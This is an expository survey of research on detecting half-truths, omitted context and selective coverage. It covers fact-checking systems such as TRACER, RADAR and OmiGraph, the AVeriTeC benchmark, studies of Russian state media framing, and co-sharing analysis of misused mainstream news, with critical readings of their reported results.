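To recognise the sentence about the two closed libraries as a half-truth, a program has to retrieve information about the three new ones and detect that it changes what a reader would conclude from the sentence. Ordinary claim verification won't do this, because the new libraries don't make the sentence false.

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, illustrate the problem with a politician who boasts of a 50-year low in unemployment and presents it as proof that the government's economic policies work. They list four pieces of evidence:

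| Evidence | In the claim? | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is 3.5%, the lowest in 50 years | Yes | Supports it |
| Most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work | No | Weakens it |
| Many discouraged workers no longer count as unemployed | No | Weakens it |
| Hospitality and retail added a lot of jobs | No | Little |

An ordinary fact-checking program finds the official figure and labels the claim true, because none of the other facts contradicts that figure. But a listener who knew about the part-time jobs and the discouraged workers would probably think less of the government's record.

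The example is slightly unfair to ordinary fact-checking programs, because the politician says outright that the policies are working. A careful fact-checker could object that low unemployment doesn't prove this, whatever facts the politician left out. A politician who gave only the figure and let listeners credit the government would be harder to catch.

### How TRACER revises a verdict

Tang and colleagues built TRACER, a program that re-examines the verdicts of other fact-checking programs, especially verdicts of "true". It works in four steps:

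1. Separate presented from hidden evidence. A trained language model decides whether the claim already expresses each piece of evidence. Here the 3.5% figure is presented and the other three facts are hidden.
2. Infer the conclusion that the claim invites. A version of GPT-4o-mini, trained on examples, writes it as a sentence. For the bare unemployment figure, this might be "The government has made workers better off."
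3. Test which hidden facts would overturn that conclusion. A model lists assumptions behind it, such as "The new jobs are secure." It then supposes that each assumption is false and judges whether the conclusion becomes less likely. For the assumptions that matter, TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict them. Tang and colleagues call these sentences critical hidden evidence.
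4. Revise the verdict. Without critical hidden evidence, the original verdict stands. Otherwise, a model considers the new evidence alongside the first program's reasoning and chooses again.

Step 3 should remove the detail that the jobs were in hospitality and retail, because the conclusion doesn't depend on which industries were hiring. Tang and colleagues write this step in the notation of causal inference, as ΔP(Z | do(A = ¬A)), the change in the probability of conclusion Z when assumption A is made false. In practice, TRACER has a language model pick one of three answers (more likely, less likely or no change) instead of calculating a probability.

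One real claim in the tests was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a method that splits a claim into parts and checks each one, labelled it true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies. It found evidence that electricity rates had risen faster under George W. Bush and changed the verdict to half-true.

### Results on PolitiFact claims

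To test TRACER, Tang and colleagues created PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset of 14,994 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The test set has 2,000 claims, of which 93 are true, 406 half-true and 1,501 false. The table gives scores for finding the half-true claims. The "step-by-step prompt" is an instruction to a language model to reason before it answers. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test set.

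| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 0.537 | 0.379 | 0.444 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 0.553 | 0.668 | 0.605 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.450 | 0.638 | 0.528 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 0.485 | 0.793 | 0.602 |
| Label every claim half-true | 0.203 | 1.000 | 0.337 |

With TRACER, HiSS found 271 of the 406 half-true claims, up from 154, and its precision rose slightly. But HiSS was a weak starting point. The step-by-step prompt found 63.8% of the half-true claims without TRACER, though with more false alarms. The two methods also used different models, GPT-3.5-turbo for HiSS and GPT-4o-mini for the prompt. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reran HiSS with GPT-4o-mini. In that test, TRACER raised its F1 from 0.512 to 0.615, a gain of 10 points, down from 16 points with GPT-3.5-turbo.

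Tang and colleagues also added TRACER's parts to HiSS one at a time. Adding the inferred conclusion raised the half-true F1 from 0.444 to 0.509, and adding the assumptions raised it to 0.612. The test of which assumptions matter then lowered it slightly, to 0.605, but raised the average F1 across all three labels from 0.617 to 0.657. So this test mainly prevents mistakes on claims that are not half-true.

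The TRACER paper concludes that the method's gains did not come at the expense of true and false claims, because the F1 for both also rose. This is too generous for true claims. If every claim received one of the three labels, the published scores imply that HiSS alone correctly labelled about 59 of the 93 true claims, while HiSS with TRACER correctly labelled only about 34. The F1 for true claims still rose because far fewer half-true and false claims were labelled true. This may be an acceptable trade for someone who wants to catch half-truths, but it means that more politicians would have accurate and complete claims labelled half-true or false.

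### Evidence from finished fact-checks

The evidence in PolitiFact-Hidden comes from PolitiFact's own articles. Tang and colleagues removed the paragraphs that explained the verdict, but a journalist had gathered the remaining material to reach that verdict. The comparison with Bush is presumably in the article because the journalist thought the claim about utility bills needed it. A program checking a new claim has no such article, so this test shows how well TRACER can pick out the critical fact after somebody else has found it.

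The verdicts may also have influenced the dataset in less obvious ways. The prompt that filtered out irrelevant evidence and the prompt that produced the example conclusions for training both included PolitiFact's ruling. And because the test claims go back to 2020, the language models' training data may have included some of PolitiFact's verdicts.

PolitiFact has six ratings, and the half-true class in PolitiFact-Hidden combines "mostly true" with "half true". A claim that needs a small clarification therefore counts the same as one that seriously misleads, and there are no separate scores for the two. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) instead counted "mostly true" as true and combined "half true" with "barely true", which PolitiFact now calls "mostly false".

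Their detector reached an F1 of 0.82, averaged over three classes. This isn't comparable with TRACER's 0.605, because the classes were grouped differently and the detector's input included sentences from the fact-checkers' explanations. For a Florida Democratic Party advertisement, the input contained the phrase "the ad exaggerates", which nearly gives the detector the answer. The advertisement accused Governor Rick Scott of cutting education to pay for tax breaks for big corporations. PolitiFact rated it half true because it exaggerated who benefited and because the connection between the two policies was unclear. Both objections are to what the advertisement said, so even a "half true" rating doesn't guarantee that a claim is accurate but incomplete.

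TRACER also depends on a model's guess about what the speaker wants people to conclude. Tang and colleagues had two annotators check 100 of the dataset's conclusions, and the annotators confirmed 92% to 99% of the model's favourable ratings on each of four criteria. But a conclusion counted as "plausible" as long as it didn't contradict the claim. The check didn't establish what readers would conclude, and some readers of the sentence about utility bills may learn only that bills are higher.

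Newer models seem good at this step. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gave five models 2,216 fact-checked messages with a little context and asked what a reader would probably take from each. Depending on the model, 84% to 97% of the answers fully matched the reference interpretation, and Claude Fable 5 did best. This is encouraging for TRACER's second step, though the context sometimes gave the answer away. For example, a post by West Virginia's governor, Jim Justice, about credit card debt passing $1 trillion came with the context that he was criticising Joe Biden's economic policies. Also, a model drafted the reference interpretations and people checked them, but no readers were surveyed.

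The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, for example by omission, exaggeration or fabrication. The best F1, averaged over the possible answers, was 0.52. Yi attributes this to the lack of outside evidence, which matters most when something is missing from the message. Omission or selective presentation was the main problem in 17.6% of the messages with an identified cause, slightly more than the 16.1% that involved fabrication or alteration.

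### Searching for the missing fact

*Debating the Unspoken* is a more realistic test, because its program, RADAR, has to search for evidence. RADAR retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 41,952 documents. One language model, playing a politician, then makes the best case for the claim. Another, playing a scientist, looks for missing context and weak support. After up to three rounds of debate, a third model labels the claim true, half-true or false.

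With GPT-4o-mini, RADAR's half-true F1 on PolitiFact-Hidden was 0.611 when it had all of PolitiFact's evidence and 0.565 when it had to search the benchmark's own collection. The drop is modest, but the missing fact is more likely to be in that collection than in the results of an ordinary web search. Performance still depends heavily on retrieval. In a smaller test with another model, RADAR's half-true F1 fell from 0.615 with 20 passages to 0.418 with one.

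The table shows how RADAR, FIRE and D2D handled the half-true claims when all three used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and searched for evidence. FIRE alternates between searching and checking, and D2D stages a debate between fixed sides for and against each claim.

| Program | Half-true claims labelled true | Half-true claims labelled half-true | Half-true claims labelled false | True claims labelled half-true |
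|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 155 of 406 | 126 of 406 | 125 of 406 | 9 of 93 |
| D2D | 71 of 406 | 175 of 406 | 160 of 406 | 39 of 93 |
| RADAR | 45 of 406 | 260 of 406 | 101 of 406 | 31 of 93 |

FIRE labelled 38% of the half-truths as true, compared with 11% for RADAR. FIRE's half-true F1 was 0.321, slightly worse than labelling every claim half-true. But RADAR also labelled a third of the true claims half-true, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the debate can lead RADAR to downgrade a true claim over minor objections.

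True claims are rare in the test set, so these false alarms would be a bigger problem outside it. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 true and complete statements and 100 half-truths. At the rates in the table, RADAR would flag 64 of the half-truths and about 333 of the complete statements, so about five in six flags would be wrong. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look doubtful, and ordinary true statements may be easier to recognise.

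The debate seems to help. When RADAR had to search for evidence, a version without debate scored 0.415 on half-truths, compared with 0.565 for the full program. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the version without debate was weak even when given all of PolitiFact's evidence. Its overall accuracy was then 69%, compared with 76% for the plain step-by-step prompt.

One of the test claims was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did this in 2012, but someone who reads the claim now may connect the sale with the war that Russia began in 2022. Leaving out the date became misleading only because of the war, so a program needs to know when people are sharing the claim. RADAR called it half-true. When the researchers replaced the politician and scientist roles with an advocate and a critic, the critic argued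 that linking the sale to the war was misleading, but the judge still chose "true".

Many of RADAR's other errors were more basic. In a sample of 50 misclassified claims, Tang and colleagues found that 28 involved overlooking a number, a date or a limit on whom the claim covered. In another 15, the debaters shifted between different meanings of a key term.

### AVeriTeC's cherry-picking class

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a broader test, with 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context, as well as claims on which sources disagree. Only 6% to 8% of the claims have this label.

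Here are the F1 scores for each class:

| Program | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting or cherry-picking | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, with the annotators' evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Original system, with its own search | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| RADAR, with retrieved evidence | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.24 | – |

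RADAR's scores are only roughly comparable with the others because it used three labels instead of four. Labeling every claim "conflicting" would give an F1 of about 0.12 to 0.14, so the original system was hardly better than that even when given the right evidence.

The original system used a crude rule that caused much of the trouble. It compared each piece of evidence with the claim and chose the conflicting label if one piece supported the claim and another refuted it. But it often mistook extra context for refutation, so about 90% of the claims it labeled conflicting belonged in other classes. The rule also suits half-truths poorly. For example, evidence about part-time jobs doesn't refute an unemployment figure, so a system that judged each piece of evidence correctly would label the claim "supported".

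Later developers had similar trouble. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes several prototypes that scored close to zero on this class. The developers also tried to train a separate model to recognise it, but the model failed to learn, and they blamed the shortage of examples.

Newer models do better, though they still often choose a simple verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models the annotators' evidence for 150 claims in the conflicting class. One prompt explained the label in detail, included three examples and warned against reducing such cases to "refuted". The models still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of the claims, with both GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 30%. With a prompt that only named the labels, all four did so for 59% to 64% of the claims.

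The two proprietary models could often identify the conflict. Xu asked them separately whether the evidence contained substantial support and substantial refutation, and told them to quote both. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. This resembles the Klitschko debate, in which the critic's objection didn't change the verdict. Xu had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so they might do better with more reasoning.

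Some of the labels are debatable, too. One claim in the conflicting class is "face masks cause hypoxia" (lack of oxygen). The evidence refutes this for healthy people but raises a concern about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. Many fact-checkers would call the general claim false. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed reasonably well on verdicts overall (0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Schlichtkrull and colleagues give no separate figure for this class. Xu's results also don't separate the models' errors on technically true claims from their errors on claims where sources genuinely disagree.

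### News previews and their articles

Missing context is much easier to find when it is in the article behind a headline. *What's Left Unsaid?* introduces MM-Misleading, a set of 6,000 news previews, each with a headline, an image and a full article. To label them, the researchers had a model write what a reader would conclude from the preview, and then from the whole article. A preview counted as misleading if the difference substantially changed the reader's understanding of the event.

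Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. Three people then checked the 1,000 test previews, and the labels matched their judgements more than 94% of the time. The labels are probably reliable, but dropping the previews on which the models disagreed removed hard cases, which makes the test easier than real news.

| Model | Precision for misleading previews | Recall for misleading previews |
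|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| OMGuard | 0.84 | 0.88 |

OMGuard is the small Qwen model, trained to compare the two conclusions and explain the difference. It found more than twice as many misleading previews as it did before training, and more than a model about 30 times its size. But half of the test previews were misleading. If only one in ten were, the share of OMGuard's flags that are correct would fall to about 38%, because it wrongly flags 16% of the previews that aren't misleading.

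In 67% of the misleading previews, the main problem was missing background or conditions, which a few words can often supply. The researchers allowed corrected headlines at most three extra words. An editor could have fixed the *Tribune*'s headline about the Miami doctor within that limit by adding "no link found". By the researchers' measure, OMGuard detected and corrected 75% of the misleading previews, compared with 27% or less for the model before training.

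The problem can lie in the image or the article as well as the headline. When the researchers prepared their reference corrections, rewriting the headline fixed 88% of the previews in which the text caused the problem, but only 46% of those in which the image did. When the article itself leaves out the missing fact, finding the omission requires other reports of the same event.

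## Selective coverage in Russian state media and across news outlets

An outlet can also steer its audience by how much it covers a subject over months or years, which no single article reveals. Scholars use "agenda-setting" for the choice of topics and "framing" for the choice of which aspects of a topic to stress. Every newsroom does both. To find out whether these choices serve a government, researchers need a record of events that doesn't come from the news. Two studies of Russian media used economic statistics as that record.

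### *Izvestia* and the Russian stock market

In *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018) tested whether *Izvestia*, a widely read newspaper under strong government influence, wrote more about the United States when Russia's economy worsened. They collected 118,532 articles from 2003 to 2016, about 718 a month. They measured US coverage as the share of articles that mentioned the country at least twice, and as the frequency of mentions among all words. Both measures rose when the economy was weak. A value of −1 in the table would mean that coverage and the economy always moved in exactly opposite directions.

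| Economic measure | Correlation with share of articles | Correlation with frequency of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, yearly | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| GDP, quarterly | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| RTS stock index, monthly | −0.54 | −0.52 |

The yearly figures cover only 14 years, and two series can drift in opposite directions for unrelated reasons. One year, 2008, didn't fit the pattern. Russian GDP peaked, yet *Izvestia* wrote a lot about the US, which had a financial crisis and a presidential election.

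Field and colleagues therefore switched to percentage changes from one month to the next, which removes long-term drift. They tested for Granger causality, which means that past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts:

change in US coverage = α × last month's change in US coverage + β × last month's change in the stock index

β was −0.31 for the share of articles and −0.35 for the frequency of mentions. Chance would produce links this strong only 3% to 4% of the time. Changes in the index two months earlier had no significant effect, and changes in US coverage didn't predict the stock market.

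The effect is small. If a fifth of *Izvestia*'s monthly articles, or about 144, mentioned the US at least twice, a 10% fall in the index would predict four or five more such articles the following month.

Granger causality also doesn't prove that one series causes the other, because a third event may drive both. American sanctions, for example, could push Russian shares down in one month and receive heavy newspaper coverage in the next. An independent newspaper would then show the same pattern, but Field and colleagues didn't test one for comparison.

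*Propaganda during Economic Crises* (Adiguzel, 2025) made that kind of comparison in Turkey, using 700,000 articles from two major newspapers and an online outlet. During an economic crisis at home, pro-government outlets increased their coverage of foreign economies by 48%. Negative news about foreign economies rose by 83% in pro-government media compared with opposition media. Both sides had the same world events to report, so those events can't easily explain the difference. Adiguzel's explanation is that bad news from abroad makes the situation at home seem better by comparison. In a Russian example from a Kennan Institute blog post, state television covered the collapse of Monarch Airlines, a British company most Russians had never heard of, suggesting that airlines fail everywhere.

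Field and colleagues also examined how *Izvestia* wrote about the US. They started from English-language articles in which annotators had marked frames such as morality, economics, or security and defence. They extracted the most characteristic words for each frame, translated them into Russian, and used a language model to find related words. An article counted as using a frame if it contained at least three words from that frame's list.

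After the stock market's worst months, articles about the US contained more words about bombs, missiles, Iraq, North Korea and Guantanamo. A time-lag test of this pattern gave a p-value of 0.005, but the test is partly circular because the researchers had chosen those words for becoming more common after the worst months and less common after the best ones. This list of security words was also among the weaker ones. When two native speakers had to pick out the one word among six that came from another frame, they succeeded 63% of the time for security and 100% for economics.

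The articles the researchers read from those months focused on American wrongdoing, threats to Americans or American military weakness. Every sentence in an article about Guantanamo, for example, can be accurate. The time-lag test doesn't depend on accuracy, but it can't flag an individual article because it measures a pattern across 13 years of one newspaper's coverage.

### Bad news on Channel One

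Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal studied what Russian state television does with bad economic news. They explained their methods in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018) and published the full study, *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News*, in 2019. Their data were 305,061 news reports that Channel One, the largest state-controlled channel, broadcast between January 1999 and July 2016. They ran three tests:

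1. Censorship. They compared each day's change in the stock index with whether Channel One mentioned the stock market that day. An impartial channel should mention it most on days of big movements and should cover big falls as often as big rises. A channel that censors bad news would cover the falls less.
2. Distortion. Online workers judged whether reports presented the stock market, the rouble, oil prices or inflation in a positive or negative light. The researchers compared these judgements with the real figures.
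3. Selective attribution. A group of 544 Russian speakers read 6,706 passages about the Russian economy. They marked whether each contained good or bad news, and whom it credited or blamed.

The channel passed the first two tests, covering falls in the stock market as often as rises and presenting bad figures as bad. But it credited President Vladimir Putin with about a quarter of the good news and blamed him for almost none of the bad. Rozenas says in the Stats and Stories podcast interview *How Autocrats Use Statistics* that Putin's share of the blame was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The channel blamed foreign powers for a disproportionate share of the bad news.

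Rozenas had expected to find censorship. He suggests that economic trouble is hard to hide because people notice rising prices and neighbours who can't find work. They are less likely to know about a protest in a distant city, and he says state media do suppress news of protests and official corruption. Shifting the blame may also be safer than lying. Menzner and Leidner cite research that found readers judge cherry-picking much less harshly than false information.

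The idea of basing propaganda on true facts is old. Rozenas and Stukal quote a 1927 Nazi guideline that told party members "to take truth and only truth as the foundation of our propaganda". The Nazis didn't follow it, but Joseph Goebbels also advised interpreting bad news to suit the party instead of distorting it.

Claim verification would struggle with selective attribution because the stated causes are often real. The Moscow Times' *Putin Stance on Ruble Crisis Echoed by Russian State Media* reports that the presenter Dmitry Kiselyov attributed the rouble's fall to global economic shifts, sanctions and what he called a civil war in Ukraine, but not to government policy. A fact-checker could confirm that sanctions hurt the rouble without noticing that the list of causes was incomplete.

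Some bad news comes from abroad, so even an honest channel wouldn't divide blame equally. Rozenas and Stukal didn't check whether each attribution was justified. Still, the president probably didn't deserve credit for a quarter of the good news over 17 years and blame for almost none of the bad.

Their finding of no censorship should be treated with more caution, because journalists have documented exceptions. When the rouble fell to a record low of 40 to the dollar on 6 October 2014, Channel One and its main state rival, Rossia-1, did not mention it in their main evening bulletins. During the global financial crisis, The Moscow Times' *Economic Crisis Will Not Be Televised* reported that television channels were ignoring or playing down Russia's troubles while covering American turmoil bluntly.

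*Russian Media Downplay Extent of Ruble Crisis* (Amos, 2014) describes a subtler example from 16 December 2014, when a Channel One newsreader mentioned the rouble's "historic lows" but the screen showed the central bank's official rate of 61.15 to the dollar. The market rate had already passed 71.94. The official rate was genuine, but a dollar cost about 18% more than viewers would have thought.

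The censorship test could miss all of this. It measures whether the channel mentioned a subject at any time that day, so a brief morning item counts as much as the lead story in the evening. It also averages over 17 years, and its result depends on treating equal coverage of good and bad news as normal. Some Western media give bad economic news more attention because it sells, and compared with them Channel One might seem to underreport it. Rozenas and Stukal reasonably reject that comparison because commercial interests, not politics, cause the Western imbalance, but a different standard could have changed the result.

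In the interview, Rozenas describes a study of Russian television and voting in Ukraine in 2014. The government had banned Russian channels from cable, but some people near the border could still receive them by aerial. Those who had access and watched were more likely to vote for pro-Russian parties. This finding is about Russian television as a whole, including any false reports, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selective attribution.

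### Finding the statements an outlet leaves out

Most subjects have no equivalent of a daily stock index, so researchers compare which facts different outlets select, as *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) recommends.

Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, built a program that makes this comparison in four steps:

1. Group articles about the same event by comparing their headlines and opening paragraphs.
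2. Split the articles into sentences and pool them.
3. Decide which sentences are important. A language model receives each sentence together with an article about the event from another outlet.
4. Search each article for every important sentence, accepting different wording if the meaning is close enough. The program lists those it can't find as cherry-picked.

For training, the researchers chose 82 controversial events, such as the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, from the coverage of 41 outlets. Ten annotators from a university laboratory read an article from a source rated as least biased, such as Reuters, and then rated the importance of sentences from all the coverage. The researchers discarded sentences on which the annotators disagreed too much, which left 3,346 examples.

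A small language model given only the sentence was right 62% of the time, no better than calling every sentence important, which would have been right about 64% of the time. With 100 words of a Reuters article as context, its accuracy rose to 85%. The best model, with 500 words of context, reached 90% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89. These scores measure only step 3, the judgement of importance. Nobody had labelled which omissions were cherry-picking, so the researchers couldn't calculate precision or recall for the whole program.

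Instead, they ran it on 2,453 other events and compared each outlet's average number of missing statements with its bias rating.

| Bias rating | Outlets | Important statements missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 15.1 |
| Left-centre | 15 | 10.3 |
| Centre | 2 | 8.4 |
| Right-centre | 5 | 8.3 |
| Right | 7 | 8.9 |

Omissions rose with stronger bias on the left, but right-wing outlets scored almost the same as centrist ones. Jaradat and colleagues nevertheless see an overall rise. The correlation between omissions and bias was 0.28 with one set of ratings and 0.32 with another, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The ratings also cover other kinds of bias, so even a perfect omission detector might not match them closely.

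The score for the two centre outlets is more troubling, because the program listed more than eight important statements as missing from their typical article, out of an average of about 40 per event. Unless these outlets were cherry-picking heavily, most of those flags must be ordinary editing or mistakes by the program. The researchers acknowledge two likely sources of error: the program can fail to recognise a reworded statement, and it can miss a second article in which the outlet reported the fact.

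### OmiGraph

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, use omissions for another purpose, to help decide whether a story is false. Their program, OmiGraph, works as follows:

1. It searches the previous three days' news for the articles most similar to the story.
2. It splits the story and those articles into sentences, which become the points of a graph.
3. It links the points. Links within an article represent how its sentences relate. For links between the story and other articles, GPT-4o-mini describes what the story left out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions".
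4. A neural network updates the numbers that represent each sentence, using the sentences linked to it and the descriptions on the links.
5. The program combines the result with the output of an existing detector and labels the story real or fake.

Wang and colleagues added OmiGraph to nine existing detectors and tested them on English and Chinese social media posts. OmiGraph raised F1 by 5.4 points on average. The table shows three of the nine detectors: BERT trained on labelled posts, GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt, and NEP, which already compares a post with recent news.

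| Detector | English F1, alone | English F1, with OmiGraph | Chinese F1, alone | Chinese F1, with OmiGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| NEP | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o-mini improved the most, probably because it wasn't trained on these posts, while OmiGraph was. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average gain is 4.2 points. All nine detectors improved on both datasets, so the benefit seems real, but it isn't clear that omissions explain all of it.

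In one experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the outside articles and had a language model guess what each English post had left out. BERT with OmiGraph then had an F1 of 0.742, compared with 0.753 with real articles and 0.711 for BERT alone, so nearly three-quarters of the gain remained without any comparison with other coverage. The researchers present this as an advantage because the program can work without a news archive. But it also suggests that much of the gain comes from the language model's interpretation of the post itself.

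As with Jaradat and colleagues' program, nobody labelled the omissions. The posts are labelled only "real" or "fake", so the 5.4 points measure improvement in finding false posts. An accurate post that omits a crucial fact could be labelled "real" and, like the *Tribune*'s vaccine story, serve as an example of acceptable news.

OmiGraph's descriptions of motive are not evidence of intent, because the prompt for GPT-4o-mini describes omissions as intentional. One real post reported that a Nanjing power company had inspected its lines. OmiGraph found that the post left out power shortages elsewhere in southern China, and it described the motive as avoiding public concern about supply. A local company has little reason to mention those shortages in a notice about an inspection.

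The comparison articles may not cover the same event. For a post about patients rushing to register at a Beijing hospital, they included a story about a six-seat van carrying 51 people.

### Five outlets and four facts

Suppose five outlets report the opening of a new city hospital:

| Fact | *Courier* | *Echo* | *Globe* | *Herald* | Radio bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 200 beds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
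| It cost twice its budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It opened two years late | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The old hospital, with 250 beds, is closing | No | No | Yes | No | No |

A simple program might count a fact as important if most outlets report it. The first three facts qualify, and the *Herald* and the radio bulletin each omit two of them, so both get the same score. The *Herald* had a full page and filled much of it with praise from the mayor, so its omissions look deliberate, while the radio bulletin lasted only 20 seconds. Adjusting for length would help, but a long article may also omit a fact because the reporter couldn't confirm it or thought it dull.

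The simple program also misses the most important omission. The city is losing 50 beds, but the program doesn't count the closure as important because only the *Globe* reports it. The *Courier* and the *Echo* therefore get perfect scores, although their readers probably believe that the city has gained beds.

Jaradat and colleagues' model could do better here because it assesses what a sentence contributes, not how many outlets include it. They also tested LexRank, which relies on repetition. It performed worse than most of their other models, partly because it missed important facts that few articles mentioned. But their model can identify the closure as important only if at least one outlet reports it, and only the *Globe* did.

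The model's estimates of importance may also be biased. Its annotators had just read a report from a source such as Reuters, and may have undervalued facts that such sources usually leave out. The researchers found that a combined summary of one left-wing and one right-wing article worked about as well as a neutral report. Such a summary should help against partisan slant, but not when both sides ignore the same fact.

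Outlets that copy one another cause a further problem. If the *Courier* and the *Echo* printed the same news agency report, there are only four independent accounts, and two of them mention the cost and the delay. Neither fact then has a majority, so the *Herald*'s score becomes perfect as well. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes using plagiarism detection methods to trace copied and paraphrased passages between outlets, which could let a program count each source once.

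In Jaradat and colleagues' own illustration, Reuters and the right-wing site Newsmax published identical articles about Donald Trump's plan to attend the Davos economic forum. CNBC, which the researchers class as left-wing, left out that he had attended before but mentioned his threat of tariffs on French champagne and cheese. The researchers treat CNBC's omission as cherry-picking, though it doesn't obviously favour anyone. A critic could equally accuse Reuters of cherry-picking for omitting the tariff threat.

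Neither Jaradat and colleagues' program nor OmiGraph can flag an outlet for ignoring an event, because there is no article to check. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) treats this as a separate form of bias called event selection. A program could list the events that each outlet skipped, but only if another outlet had covered them. If two state channels both left a record low for the rouble out of the evening news, comparing them would not reveal the omission. Exchange-rate data would reveal it, just as a register of hospital beds would reveal the missing closure and the police log reveals the selection of burglaries. But Rozenas and Stukal concede that their methods work mostly for economic news.

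## Finding misused mainstream news through who shares it

A reader can also be selective, by posting one accurate story from a careful newspaper as proof of something it doesn't support. On 23 November 2022, *The Washington Post* published an article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The article explained why this was not an argument against vaccination. But in *More deaths among vaccinated Americans not a reason to avoid vaccines*, Cercone (2022) found that social media posts shared the headline alone, one with the caption "Looks like your experimental jab was pointless". The *Post* later changed the headline.

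Like the *Tribune*'s vaccine story, the original headline would pass both claim verification and source labeling. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, look for such stories by checking whether the people who share a story also share links from outlets that regularly publish false news.

### Why most of the dead were vaccinated

Suppose a country has a million adults, of whom 80% are vaccinated, and the unvaccinated die of covid at three times the rate of the vaccinated.

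| | People | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 800,000 | 10 | 80 | 57% |
| Unvaccinated | 200,000 | 30 | 60 | 43% |

Vaccinated people are the majority of the dead because there are four times as many of them. If everyone had died at the unvaccinated rate, there would have been 300 deaths instead of 140. In general, if v is the vaccinated share of the population and r is how many times higher the death rate is among the unvaccinated:

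vaccinated share of deaths = v ÷ [v + r × (1 − v)]

When r is 3, this share passes one half as soon as more than 75% of people are vaccinated.

The real figures were similar. *Why Do Vaccinated People Represent Most COVID-19 Deaths Right Now?* (Cox, Amin et al., 2022) reports that 79% of American adults were vaccinated. Vaccinated people accounted for 58% of COVID-19 deaths in August 2022, so unvaccinated adults were dying at roughly 2.7 times the rate of vaccinated adults. This ratio understates the vaccine's benefit because vaccinated people were older on average. In CDC figures for late September, which probably adjust for age, unvaccinated people died at about five times the rate of vaccinated people without the newest booster.

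Vaccinated people's share of covid deaths rose from about 3 in 10 in autumn 2021 to 6 in 10 by April 2022. The vaccination rate rose only slightly over that time, so population share doesn't fully explain the increase. Cox and colleagues also point to fading protection and to immunity that unvaccinated people had gained from infection. The headline therefore reported a real change, which was a reason to get a booster.

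### Co-sharing scores

Goel and colleagues used a panel of more than 1.6 million US Twitter users. Earlier researchers had matched the accounts to voter records by name and location, so they likely belong to real people. Goel's team kept about 420,000 news articles that at least 20 panel members had shared in tweets between May 2018 and November 2021. About 24,000 of the articles came from 276 outlets that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, lists as regularly publishing false content. The researchers call every article from these outlets "fake news", even if it is true.

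The researchers then built a graph in which each article is a point. A line connects a "fake" article to a reliable one if some users shared both, and the number of those users gives the line its weight. Popular articles will have some sharers in common by chance, so the weight needs a correction. If users chose articles independently:

expected number sharing both = sharers of article A × sharers of article B ÷ all users

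The table applies this simplified formula to two pairs of articles among the study's 450,000 remaining users.

| Sharers of each article | Users who shared both | Expected by chance | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.0014 | 7,200 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.14 | 72 |

An overlap of ten users is much more surprising when both articles are obscure. The researchers' algorithm is more elaborate, but it also compares the observed overlap with what the articles' popularity alone would produce.

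A mainstream article counted as co-shared if any of its pairs scored in the top 1%, and as a control if none reached the top 5%. The researchers excluded the articles in between, leaving about 91,000 co-shared articles and 51,000 controls.

The "top 1%" is less strict than it sounds because it refers to pairs of articles. Each mainstream article could pair with any of 24,000 others and needed only one strong match to be included, so the co-shared group contains 23% of all the mainstream articles. That is too large a share of mainstream news to call misused. "Mainstream" is also a loose term. The paper says these outlets had to be among the 500 most visited sites, but then counts about 2,000 of them.

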